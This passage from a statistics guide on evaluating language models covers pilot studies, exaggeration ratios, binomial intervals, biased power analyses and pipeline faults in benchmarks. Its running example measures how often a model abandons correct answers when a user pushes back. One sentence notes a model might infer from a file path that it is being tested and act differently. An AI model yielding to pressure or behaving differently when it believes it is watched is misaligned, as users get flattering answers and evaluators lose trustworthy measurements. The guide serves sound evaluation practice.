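The second term is the probability of a significant estimate in the wrong direction, so dividing it by the power gives the Type S error rate. Gelman and Carlin calculate the exaggeration ratio by simulation. They draw many estimates around the true effect, keep the significant ones and average their sizes. For a true effect of 5 points and a variance of 0.1975, this gives:

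| Questions | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.5% | 2.2 |
| 200 | 36% | 0.05% | 1.7 |
| 621 | 80% | Practically none | 1.1 |

Pilots that reached significance would report an effect of about 24 points on average. Only an overestimate can be significant in such a small sample. Gelman and Carlin therefore call it a misconception that a significant result is more impressive when a small sample made the effect harder to detect.

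One of Gelman and Carlin's examples, a study of voting preferences, has a standard error close to the pilot's. It reported a difference of 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls had moved by only 7 points during the election campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points the upper end of what was plausible. With a true effect of 2 points, such a study has 6% power, 24% of its significant results have the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio is 9.7. Another example, on parents' attractiveness and the sex of their children, had 2,972 respondents but was still far too small, because Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference in the probability of having a girl to be well under 1 percentage point.

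In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue that these measures help neither to design studies nor to interpret results, although they can be useful in teaching. They prefer the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that can be significant, or estimates that correct for selection. In the blog post *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) calls the idea of a Type S error conceptually incoherent. Gelman replied below the post that he rarely uses the measures himself because he rarely selects results by significance, but that he still recommends them to researchers who do.

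The dispute makes little difference to a 20-question pilot. An observed effect would have to reach 19.5 points to be statistically significant, and calculating this critical effect size requires no assumption about the true effect. Calculating the exaggeration ratio does require one, but the ratio shows how much a typical significant result would overstate the true effect.

Gelman and Carlin also object to planning for the smallest effect of interest, because the true effect may well be smaller. If pressure raised the rate by only 1 point in the running example, the 621-question study would have about 9% power, and its significant estimates would average 4.3 points. The 5-point target still limits the risk of missing an effect that matters, but it doesn't make every significant estimate accurate. The team should therefore also calculate the exaggeration ratio for smaller effects it considers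 plausible.

### Intervals for the rates are wide

The pilot also gives a rate for each condition. Suppose the model abandons none of its 20 answers in the neutral condition and three under pressure. There are several ways to calculate a 95% interval for each rate:

| Method | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.6% to 30.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 5.2% to 36.0% |
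| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.1% to 16.1% | 5.4% to 36.3% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. For 0 of 20, the upper limit is the rate p at which the probability of 20 kept answers in a row is 2.5%. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025 gives 16.8%, so a behaviour that never appeared in the pilot could still occur in about one exchange in six.

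The normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, gives impossible results in both columns. Its interval has zero width when the observed rate is zero, and its interval for 3 of 20 includes negative rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. They also drew 100 true rates evenly from between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each rate, and checked how often various intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, but Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at every size.

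When Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons with small samples, all the non-Bayesian methods had coverage well below the nominal level. These simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because it assumed the same even spread of rates that was used to generate the data. In further simulations without this advantage, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the normal approximation and often did better. They deliberately give no exact sample size above which the approximation becomes safe.

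In the running example, if the true neutral rate is 10%, about 12% of pilots contain no abandoned answer, and the normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width. By exact calculation, its interval contains the true rate in 88% of pilots, compared with 96% for Wilson's and 99% for Clopper–Pearson's. The Clopper–Pearson interval is more cautious, but Wilson's is closer to the intended 95%.

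### Two subjects tell even less

The figures so far assume 20 independent questions. A team that wants to save effort might take ten from law and ten from chemistry. If the claim covers new subjects, the t-test on subject means then has only two averages and one degree of freedom, so the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 standard errors to 12.7. Suppose the effect is 20 points in law and 30 in chemistry. The mean is 25 points and the standard error is half the gap, or 5 points, so the mean is only 5 standard errors from zero. The p-value is 12.6%, although the effect is large in both subjects.

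With τ = 6 points, the formula for grouped questions gives a detectable effect of 151 points, but two rates can differ by at most 100. The test can also fail in the opposite direction, because in about one pilot in five the two subject averages would be identical, making the standard error zero. Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem, because Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that these also gave poor coverage in small samples.

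Two subjects are also a poor guide to the other twelve. In the earlier illustration, pressure raised the rate by 9 points in seven subjects and by 1 point in the other seven. If the team picks two subjects at random, there is a 46% chance that both come from the same group of seven. The pilot would then measure an effect of 9 points or 1 point instead of the average of 5. Spreading the 20 questions over all 14 subjects avoids this without adding any questions.

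### Planning the main study on the pilot's effect

Researchers often use the pilot's estimate as the target effect in the sample-size formula. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, objects that the estimate at best indicates which effect the main study may find and does not show which effect is worth finding.

The pilot's estimate is also a poor prediction of the true effect. The table shows what happens if the true effect is 5 points and the team uses the pilot's estimate to plan for 80% power. For simplicity, the variance is known to be 0.1975.

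| Effect in the pilot | Share of pilots | Questions planned | Real power for 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative | 40% | None | – |
| 5 points | 20% | 621 | 80% |
| 10 points | 18% | 156 | 29% |
| 15 points | 12% | 69 | 15% |
| 20 points | 6% | 39 | 11% |
| 25 points or more | 4% | 25 or fewer | 9% or less |

In 40% of pilots, the team would see no increase and might give up on a real effect. In the other 60%, the estimated effect averages 11.5 points, more than twice the true effect, and the main studies have an average power of about 40% instead of 80%. The team runs a small main study when the pilot overestimates the effect, but stops instead of running a large one when the pilot underestimates it.

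*When power analyses based on pilot data are biased* (Albers and Lakens, 2018) examines this follow-up bias, including the effect of the largest sample that researchers are willing to collect. Suppose the team can run at most 300 questions. A pilot effect of 5 points would require 621, so the team would drop the study. It continues only if the pilot shows an effect of at least 10 points, which happens 39% of the time. The effect in those pilots averages 14.8 points, and the average power of the main studies falls to 20%. A lower limit on sample size thus reduces the power of the studies that go ahead, even though each one's sample size was calculated to give 80% power.

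Albers and Lakens also identify a bias from the choice of effect-size measure. They compare three measures of the share of variance an effect explains, and advise against using the common η² (eta squared) in power analyses. Differences in percentage points avoid this bias but not the follow-up bias.

*The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (Simonsohn, 2013) describes the same mechanism in replications whose sample size is based on a published effect. A team's decision to continue after a pilot has the same role as journals' preference for significant results.

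The pilot's estimate is also unreliable for deciding whether to run the main study. Sim reports simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which researchers go ahead if the pilot's effect exceeds a minimum important difference of 0.25 standard deviations. They went ahead in 19% of cases when there was no effect and in 43% when the true effect was 0.20, which is below the minimum. When the true effect was 0.50, twice the minimum, they wrongly stopped in 19% of cases. In the running example, if researchers continued whenever the pilot showed an effect of at least 5 points, they would go ahead with 60% of studies with a true effect of 5 points and 40% of studies with no effect.

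Some researchers proceed to a main study if the pilot's confidence interval contains the important difference. Sim points out that this favours small pilots, because less data gives a wider interval, which is more likely to contain that difference. In one pilot with 12 stroke patients, researchers considered a main trial warranted because the intervals for four outcomes included the 40% improvement they wanted. Three of those intervals also included a very wide range of smaller values. A 20-question pilot with two disagreements in each direction would also pass. Its estimate is zero, but its interval runs from −19.6 to 19.6 points, which includes the target of 5.

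### Adding the pilot's data to the main test

The team can legitimately include the 20 pilot questions in the main study if it planned to from the start and changes nothing after seeing the pilot results. They are then the first 20 questions of the study. If the team decides to include them only after seeing the results, that decision can depend on whether the results support the hypothesis.

Suppose pressure has no effect. The team tests its 621 new questions and, if the result is not significant, adds the pilot data and tests again. The second test raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 5.8%. With a pilot of 100 questions and a main study of 600, the rate would be about 6.8%.

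Selection has a similar effect even if the team tests only once. Suppose the team runs the main study only if the pilot shows an increase of at least 5 points, and then always pools the data from both. Every completed study then includes a pilot that showed an increase, so false positives in the expected direction rise from 2.5% to about 3.5% among those studies. These increases in the false-positive rate are modest because the pilot is small, but the benefit of pooling is also small, since the pilot's 20 questions are only 3% of the total and it's easier to write 20 new ones.

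The larger danger is that the team changed something after the pilot, such as the wording of the user's assertion. The pooled data would then mix two different experiments, and the team might have chosen the new wording because it worked well on those 20 questions. *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* (Lancaster, 2015) lists similar concerns about patients: researchers may have changed their methods after the pilot, the participants may already have received the treatment, or the sample may be unrepresentative because researchers recruited whoever was convenient.

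A language model with fixed weights retains nothing from the pilot conversations, so earlier exposure to the treatment is not a problem. But asking the same questions again doesn't produce an independent sample, because the model will tend to get the same ones wrong. The team should therefore exclude the pilot questions from the main study, not just the pilot answers.

Thabane, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *A tutorial on pilot studies*, accept pooling if researchers plan it beforehand and describe the statistical consequences in the protocol. The blinded re-estimation in the previous section meets this condition because the team commits, before collecting the early data, to keeping them.

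### What medical researchers advise about pilots

Medical statisticians have argued for years that pilots should not test whether a treatment works. Lancaster states that researchers do not design pilots for this purpose, and that a pilot's objectives should concern what is still uncertain about running the main trial. In 2004, she and her colleagues recommended relying more on confidence intervals than on hypothesis tests, because an interval shows how imprecise the estimate is. According to Sim, the official CONSORT extension for reporting pilot trials does not recommend formal tests of treatment effects.

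Many researchers have ignored this advice. *What is a pilot or feasibility study?* (Arain, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) reviewed papers from seven medical journals and found hypothesis tests in 21 of 26 pilot studies of treatments. It also followed up 90 pilots from an earlier review. Half had announced further work, but only eight led to a major study. Some journal editors and experts suggested that researchers may see no need for a main trial after a significant pilot and little use for one after an unfavourable pilot, although a pilot is too small to justify either conclusion.

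Researchers can also use the label "pilot" to excuse a small sample. Thabane and colleagues quote applicants to an ethics board who argued that someone else had reached statistical significance with six patients and they would have twice as many. Arain and colleagues suspect that some authors use the label hoping that reviewers will be more lenient. A team that tests a language model on only 20 questions because it had no time for more has a resource justification, and should report that time limited the sample size.

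There is a case for reporting the effect anyway. Thabane and colleagues list estimating a treatment effect and its variance among the scientific reasons for a pilot, though they warn that the estimate may be unrealistic. Sim accepts that ignoring information is normally unwise and that researchers may look at the estimate for informal reassurance. But he thinks such estimates may mislead more than they enlighten, and he would let them influence the decision to proceed only in combination with other solid evidence, for instance in a Bayesian decision model.

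For the running example, the best compromise is to publish the counts and the interval without a p-value. Suppose the model gives way on three questions only under pressure and on one question only in the neutral condition. The team can then report an increase of 10 points, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to 29. Readers can see from the interval that the data are compatible with a fall, no change or an increase far above the target. Leaving the estimate out would make it easier for a team to mention pilots only when they look good.

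### What the pilot may change in the plan

A pilot can inform the team's assumptions about nuisance quantities (the base rate, ψ and τ in the running example), which affect the sample size but are not what the study is about. Its estimates of these are imprecise too. With four disagreements in 20 questions, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for ψ runs from 5.7% to 43.7%, which puts the required sample size anywhere from 173 to 1,363 questions. A pilot of this size is practically useless for estimating τ or the intraclass correlation ρ, which depends on τ.

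Sim explains why an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation does less harm than an imprecise estimate of the effect. A decision to abandon the study is usually hard to reverse, but researchers can revise the standard deviation as data come in. The main concern is also that the standard deviation is underestimated, which they can guard against by increasing the estimate.

The team should therefore plan with a cautious limit instead of the pilot's best estimate. After four disagreements in 20 questions, the one-sided 80% upper limit for ψ is 0.313, which requires about 975 questions instead of 621. If the model abandoned none of its 20 neutral answers, the upper limit of 16.8% supports assuming that the base rate is at most 20%. With separate sets of questions, this assumption lowers the worst case from 1,566 to 1,091 questions per condition. Thabane and colleagues recommend a table of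 sample sizes for various values, which shows readers how much the sample size depends on the pilot.

The number of repeated answers per question can also come from a pilot, provided the pilot has enough different questions. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studies how many times to repeat a prompt that asks a model to recommend brands. (He is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.) He measures reliability as

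G = V / (V + R/n)

where V is the variance between prompts, R the variance between answers to the same prompt, and n the number of answers per prompt. Setting G to 0.80 gives n = 4R/V, so the pilot has to estimate a ratio of variances rather than an effect.

With 250 different questions, five answers to each gave a reliability of 0.96, and one or two were enough to reach 0.80. With only five versions of a single question, five answers to each gave a reliability of 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 54 answers per version if the true value were 0.27 and 19 if it were 0.52, while no number would be enough if it were 0.00. Żatuchin concludes that the small set cannot determine how many answers to collect.

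The pilot's result should not change the target effect, the direction of the test or the subjects that the claim covers. A pilot effect of 15 points doesn't make 5 points less important to the tutoring service. If all the pilot's disagreements come from law, a new hypothesis about law alone would be exploratory. To confirm it, the team would need new law questions and a sample size calculated for law.

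## Using a pilot to find faults in the pipeline

Twenty questions are too few to measure a 5-point difference, but they can show that the pipeline is broken. The pipeline is the chain of programs that builds the prompts, sends them to the model, scores the replies and calculates the result. A single reply cut off mid-sentence by a length limit is enough to show that truncation happens. A difference between two rates is much weaker evidence in a sample this small, because it could be due to chance.

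### How likely 20 questions are to expose a fault

Let π be the share of questions that a fault affects and n the number of questions in the pilot. One question escapes the fault with probability 1 − π, and all n escape it with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. The pilot therefore contains at least one affected question with probability

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

| Share of questions affected | Chance that 20 questions include one | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
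|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

A clean pilot, meaning one that finds no faults, limits how common faults can be but does not rule them out. After 20 clean questions, solving (1 − π)²⁰ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the share of questions affected. (The 16.8% in the previous section is the upper end of a two-sided interval.) A fault can change a result from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so a fault on 13.9% of the questions in one condition could shift the measured difference by up to 13.9 points, nearly three times the target effect. Most faults would cause a smaller shift, but it takes 59 clean questions to bring the upper limit below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%.

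The formula assumes that the reader recognises the fault whenever it appears. If the reader notices it in only half of the affected replies, the chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of replies with 20 questions drops from 64% to 40%.

It also assumes that faults affect questions independently. Suppose a formatting error spoils every law question and nothing else. If the pilot takes its 20 questions from two of the 14 subjects, chosen at random, it has a one-in-seven chance of including law. If it covers all 14, it will include an affected question.

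### Faults in the order of the pipeline

A fault biases the comparison if it changes the average paired difference. If it only makes that average less precise, the team can compensate with more questions.

| Fault | Sign in the pilot | Effect on the measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prompt template | The model writes the user's next message itself, does not stop, or scores far below its published accuracy | Bias, in either direction |
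| Swapped conditions | The follow-up in the transcript does not match the condition label | Bias: smaller or reversed |
| Pressure that never reaches the model | Both conditions send identical text | Bias towards zero |
| Cached answers in place of fresh ones | Long replies match word for word or arrive implausibly fast | Usually noise |
| Token limit too low | Replies stop mid-sentence at exactly the maximum length | Bias if one condition produces longer replies |
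| Refusals or unreadable replies counted as "no behaviour" | A reply that names no option has a score of 0 | Bias, usually towards zero |
| Judge errors | A person reads the reply differently | Bias |
| Rate near 0% or 100% | All results in a condition are the same | Little room for a difference |

A prompt template marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. Its effect is hard to predict. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions each, keeping the prompt content the same but adding or omitting the model's own chat template. All six were less accurate with the template. In the running example, a wrong template could make the model treat the user's assertion as part of its own answer, which would matter more under pressure than in the neutral condition.

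If the program swaps the two labels on a share s of the questions, the measured difference is (1 − 2s) times the true one. A true difference of 5 points is then measured as 4 if 10% of the questions are swapped, and as −5 if all of them are. If the assertion is missing from a share u of the pressure conversations, and the model behaves in those as it does in the neutral condition, the measured difference is (1 − u) times the true one. With 30% missing, a true difference of 5 points is measured as 3.5.

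A setting can also fail without any error message. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at cybersecurity tasks. The researchers had set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models, but two of them hardly used it. Models may also see information that researchers did not intend to show them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent behaviour, where error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark". A model could infer from this that it was in a test and behave differently.

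Caching stores replies and reuses them to avoid paying twice for the same request. If the team wants five fresh answers to each question but receives five copies of one, the estimated average difference is still unbiased. But the copies add no information, so the earlier design with 325 questions and five answers per condition would have about 53% power instead of 80%. Caching causes bias if the program ignores the follow-up when it looks up a stored reply, because the pressure condition then returns the neutral answer and every paired difference is zero.

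Token limits cap the length of a reply. Under pressure, the model may apologise and argue before it names an option, so the limit could cut off more replies in that condition. Suppose 10% of the replies under pressure and 2% of the neutral ones end too early, regardless of whether the model gives way. With true rates of 10% and 15%, the result depends on how the team scores them:

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Neutral rate | Rate under pressure | Difference |
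|---|---|---|---|
| Count as kept | 9.8% | 13.5% | 3.7 points |
| Count as abandoned | 11.8% | 23.5% | 11.7 points |
| Exclude | 10.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 points |

Excluding truncated replies works here only because truncation is unrelated to the behaviour. If the model had given way in all the truncated replies, the rates among readable replies would be 8.2% and 5.6%, and pressure would appear to make the model firmer. Raising the length limit until truncation almost disappears is safer than any rule for scoring truncated replies.

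Answer extraction can also fail on complete replies. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a fixed search pattern failed to extract an answer from 3.0% of the 12B Gemma-3 model's replies on MMLU-Pro and 47.4% of the 3B Llama-3 model's. On ARC-Easy, a simpler multiple-choice test, it failed on only 5.2% of the same Llama model's replies. A team therefore can't assume that a pattern that works for one model or test will work for another.

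Refusals can be just as uneven. One of the nine models in the UK AI Security Institute's study did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and the scoring counted these as failures. The researchers could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had not attempted. A random sample of 20 of its transcripts would have had a 99.9% chance of including such a refusal. In the running example, a model that refuses to continue after the user objects would appear to have kept its answer.

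A person can find a judge model's errors by labelling the pilot's replies from both conditions. These errors can shrink the effect or create a false one.

A rate of 0% in the neutral condition alone may be real or due to chance, but it may also come from any of the faults above. Finding no abandoned answers in either condition is more suspicious, because with the proportions in the invented run of 400 this would happen in only about 0.6% of pilots. Even a genuine rate close to 100% can ruin the study. If the model abandons 98% of its answers in the neutral condition, pressure can't add more than 2 percentage points, so the team has to change the questions or the neutral follow-up.

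### Errors that changed published results

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model. Switching to another scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its steps, raised the score to 78%. The rest of the increase came from correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one that nobody could reproduce any longer.

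The benchmark accepted numerical answers within a 95% prediction interval calculated from three runs of each task. If the three results were identical, the interval had zero width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer.

The scaffold was a design choice, not an error, but it distorted the comparison between models. With the original scaffold, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% and Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower. With the new one, Opus 4.1 lost almost 10 points and Opus 4.5 gained 36, which put the newer model more than 35 points ahead.

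*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench Airline, where agents handle requests from a simulated airline customer. In nine tasks, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding all 25 raised the share of tasks that agents could solve five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the excluded tasks.

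Their method was more likely to raise scores than to lower them. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and asked language models to check only failed runs, so they could easily have missed tasks that agents passed undeservedly. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this on CORE-Bench Hard by checking passes as well. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as an answer that an agent could read from an existing file instead of running the code.

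An error in the analysis can go unnoticed even if every transcript is sound. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and those for earlier models by less, so the mistake had exaggerated the progress between them. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task sets, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

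Errors in the control condition may be the most tempting to overlook, because they make an effect look larger. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain outputs. The papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than those published by the models' developers or by standardised evaluations such as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). In several cases, the trained model scored below the correctly measured untrained one. A low baseline alone does not disprove a gain, since the same fault may have lowered both scores. To find out whether training helped, researchers have to run both models through the same corrected pipeline.

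*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside language models. Of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain equations faster than numerical methods, 60 underreported the performance of the numerical methods. If these errors were unrelated to what the researchers hoped to find, errors favouring the numerical methods should also have been fairly common. Researchers probably look harder for faults when a result disappoints them.

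### What the pilot should contain

In the running example, the 20 questions should include at least one from each of the 14 subjects. Every question should run in both conditions and on every model in the main study. That makes 40 conversations per model.

A pilot on the cheapest model alone could miss faults that affect only the others. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, the outright refusals came mainly from two of the nine models. A weak model can also leave grading errors hidden. CORE-Bench's were hard to see when the benchmark was built, because the best agents then solved only about 20% of the tasks. Nine of the 45 tasks needed correction or removal, so a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have included at least one. But when a weak agent fails a task through its own mistakes, the result doesn't show whether the grading is also wrong.

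A person should read all 40 transcripts, including the exact text the program sent to the model, and check replies scored as "kept" as carefully as those scored as "abandoned". For collections too large to read in full, Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from every score category and adding transcripts with extreme scores, runs that hit a token limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

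Keyword searches can't replace this reading. When Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. Language models work better, though they raise many false alarms. On τ-bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had judged faulty, along with 12 that they considered sound. People also disagree with each other. Amazon researchers who separately checked the 50 tasks by hand agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on only 41. A model can therefore shortlist suspect tasks, but people have to decide which are faulty and record their reasons.

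The team should also plant cases with known answers, which can expose a systematic fault without relying on chance:

- **Stand-in models.** A short script replaces the model and gives way on every question under pressure and on none in the neutral condition. The pipeline must report a difference of +100 points. A script that does the opposite must give −100, and one that always keeps its answer must give 0. Swapped labels show up immediately.
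- **Hand-written replies.** These go straight to the scoring program or judge. They should include a clear change of answer, a polite refusal to change, a reply that names both options, a truncated reply and a switch to a third option.
- **Published scores.** The team runs the model on a standard test and compares the result with a published one. In Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, researchers did this for three versions of GPT-5.4 and got scores 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's.
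- **Simulated data.** The analysis code has to recover an effect that the team built into the data. The simulation from the planning stage can supply these data. A test of this kind might have exposed METR's curve-fitting mistake.

The comparison with published scores is the weakest of these checks, because it can't detect a fault in the follow-up messages. It also doesn't establish how close the scores need to be. All three of the Center for AI Safety's results were below OpenAI's, which could mean a small difference in set-up remained.

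### Pass criteria and repairs

The team should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any replies. For example, Thabane and colleagues describe a pilot trial of pain relief during surgery that required complete follow-up of at least 95% of participants and allowed no more than 5% to switch treatments. They distinguish four outcomes of a pilot: stop, continue with changes, continue with close monitoring, or continue as planned. Lancaster cites a review in which 27 of 28 pilot drug trials gave little or no information about planning a future trial, so readers could hardly tell which of these outcomes applied.

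For one model in the running example, the criteria could look like this:

| Check | Pass | If the pilot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the model | Correct question and follow-up in all 40 conversations | Repair and re-run |
| Stand-in models | Exactly +100, −100 and 0 points | Repair and re-run |
| Hand-written replies | Every score correct | Repair the scoring and test it on new replies |
| Truncated, refused or unreadable replies | At most 1 of 40; with exactly 1, continue with monitoring | Find the cause, repair and re-run; stop if the model refuses most conversations |
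| Range of the rates | At least one abandoned and one kept answer across both conditions | Inspect every stage and try a much stronger assertion |

The team does not use the size of the difference between the conditions to check the pipeline. If the team kept repairing the pipeline until pressure had an effect, it would select a pipeline that favours its hypothesis.

A criterion that allows some failures can still pass a faulty pipeline or fail a sound one. If 2% of replies are truncated, refused or unreadable and the replies are independent, a pilot of 40 replies that allows one failure passes about 81% of the time. If the true share is 10%, it still passes 8% of the time. Teams that want to estimate such a share precisely need a larger pilot. Thabane and colleagues describe a pilot in which they expect staff to complete a form for 75% of patients and want a margin of error of 5 percentage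 points. They say this requires 75 patients, but that number gives a standard error of 5 points and a margin of error of 9.8. The formula they cite gives 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05², or 289 patients.

After a repair, the team should rerun the affected questions to see whether the fault has gone. It then needs new questions, because the repair may have fixed only the cases that prompted it or introduced another fault. Twenty clean questions after the repair again give an upper limit of 13.9%. The team can't lower this limit by adding the earlier clean questions, because they went through the pipeline before it was repaired.

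*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly describes how METR chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set before running a separate, larger test set. In the running example, the pilot questions stay out of the main study, so the team needs extra questions in every subject for the pilot and any re-runs.

Some faults will still appear after the pilot. METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had to remove its results for the official TAU-bench agent, which was found only after the runs to contain examples from the benchmark. A pilot of 20 questions will miss a fault that affects 1% of questions about four times out of five, so the team in the running example should have a script check every reply in the main study for truncation, refusals and missing answers.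 The script can print these counts for each condition without revealing how often the model gave way. The study plan should state which counts would make the team pause the run.

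## Writing the justification and judging someone else's

One paragraph of a study plan is enough for the decisions about the claim, the target effect, the discordant share and the grouping. Readers can check it only if it includes every assumption and its source.

### The justification for the running example

Suppose the invented run of 400 questions was an earlier experiment, and the team now plans its confirmatory study. It could write:

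> The study tests whether a user's bare assertion of a wrong answer makes one named model version abandon correct answers more often than a neutral follow-up does, on questions from the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The primary test is a two-sided McNemar test at the 5% level. The target effect is 5 percentage points, because a second check on disputed answers saves the tutoring service money only if the increase is larger than that. In an earlier run of 400 questions, the two follow-ups led to different outcomes on 20%. At that rate, 50 questions per subject (700 questions) give 84% power to detect the target effect, and about 80% power to rule out a 5-point effect if there is no effect. The team assumes that the effect varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 6 points, in line with Kotawala's model comparisons. The team makes no claim about other subjects, for which the detectable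 effect would be 7.0 points. After 350 questions, a script will print only the share of questions with different outcomes, and the team will recalculate the total, keeping it between 700 and 1,568. The team will exclude a question if either reply is truncated, is a refusal or names no option. It will run 53 questions per subject, so that 700 remain if 5% are unusable.

The maximum is the worst case for an unknown base rate, 1,566, rounded up so that each subject has the same number of questions. The 5% allowance comes from the pilot criteria, which allowed one unusable reply in 40, or 2.5%. Each question needs two usable replies, so up to 5% of questions could be lost.

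A reader who doubts an assumption can work out what happens if it is wrong. For example, if the conditions actually disagree on 30% of the questions, 700 questions give only 68% power, and the recalculation would raise the total to 938. *Sample Size Justification* also recommends sharing the script and software version used for a power analysis, or the record exported by the program. If the target effect comes from an earlier publication, researchers should preferably quote the passage that reports it.

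### Allowing for several primary tests

Suppose the team tests five models and wants to claim an effect in any model whose result is significant. If pressure affects none of them and the tests are independent, five tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive in 23% of studies. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has to be significant at the 1% level.

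The sample-size calculation has to use the corrected level. Moving a two-sided test from 5% to 1% raises z for α from 1.96 to 2.58 and the first factor in the formula from 7.85 to 11.68. Each model then needs 923 questions instead of 621, about 1.5 times as many. If the team kept 621, its power for each model would fall from 80% to 59%.

Holm's correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of the five p-values with 1%, the next with 1.25%, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The smallest still has to pass at 1%, so planning for 1% remains sensible.

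The team needs no correction for multiple tests if it will make a claim only when all five tests are significant, since a single model without an effect would usually prevent the claim. But if the tests are independent and each has 80% power, all five will be significant only 33% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes 1,064 questions per model, even with each test at the 5% level.

### Allowing for unusable replies

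To end with n usable questions when a share u is lost, the team must run n/(1 − u) questions. In the earlier truncation example, 2% of neutral replies and 10% of replies under pressure were unreadable. If these losses are independent, 11.8% of questions lose at least one reply, and the team needs 57 questions per subject to keep 700 in total.

Those extra questions restore the precision but do not remove the bias, because nobody knows whether the model gave way in the unreadable replies. If it kept its answer in every unreadable reply under pressure and gave way in every unreadable neutral one, the measured rates of 10% and 15% would correspond to a true difference of 1.7 points. In the opposite case, the difference would be 13.7 points. The range is as wide as the two unreadable shares combined, here 12 points, however many questions the team runs. A study with a 5-point target should therefore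 state in advance how large that combined share may become before the team pauses the run.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, calculated such a range for real data. The study tested whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts in a conversation shifts a model's next verdict. A program could not read 9.71% of the verdicts given without any earlier conversation, compared with 6.29% to 7.38% of those given after one. The measured effect was a Cohen's d of −0.17. When Temkit filled in the unreadable verdicts in the two most extreme ways, d ranged from −0.025 to −0.32, so the direction stayed the same but the size could differ by more than a factor of ten.

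Another option is to score doubtful replies under two rules. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, compared two ways of giving models feedback on R scripts. The original scoring program read only the first code block in a reply, but some models spread their edits over several. Lamberti kept this strict rule, registered a lenient one before calculating its results, and accepted a finding about correctness only if it was significant under both.

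### When the affordable study is too small

Suppose the team can pay for only 300 questions. There are four honest ways to proceed, and the team can combine them.

The team can run the study and report the effects that 300 questions can detect. At ψ = 0.20, these are 7.1 points with 80% power, 8.2 with 90% and 9.1 with 95%. *Sample Size Justification* recommends reporting several power levels, along with the smallest estimate that could be significant and the expected width of the confidence interval. Here an estimate has to reach about 5 points to be significant, so the study would miss a true effect of 5 points about half the time.

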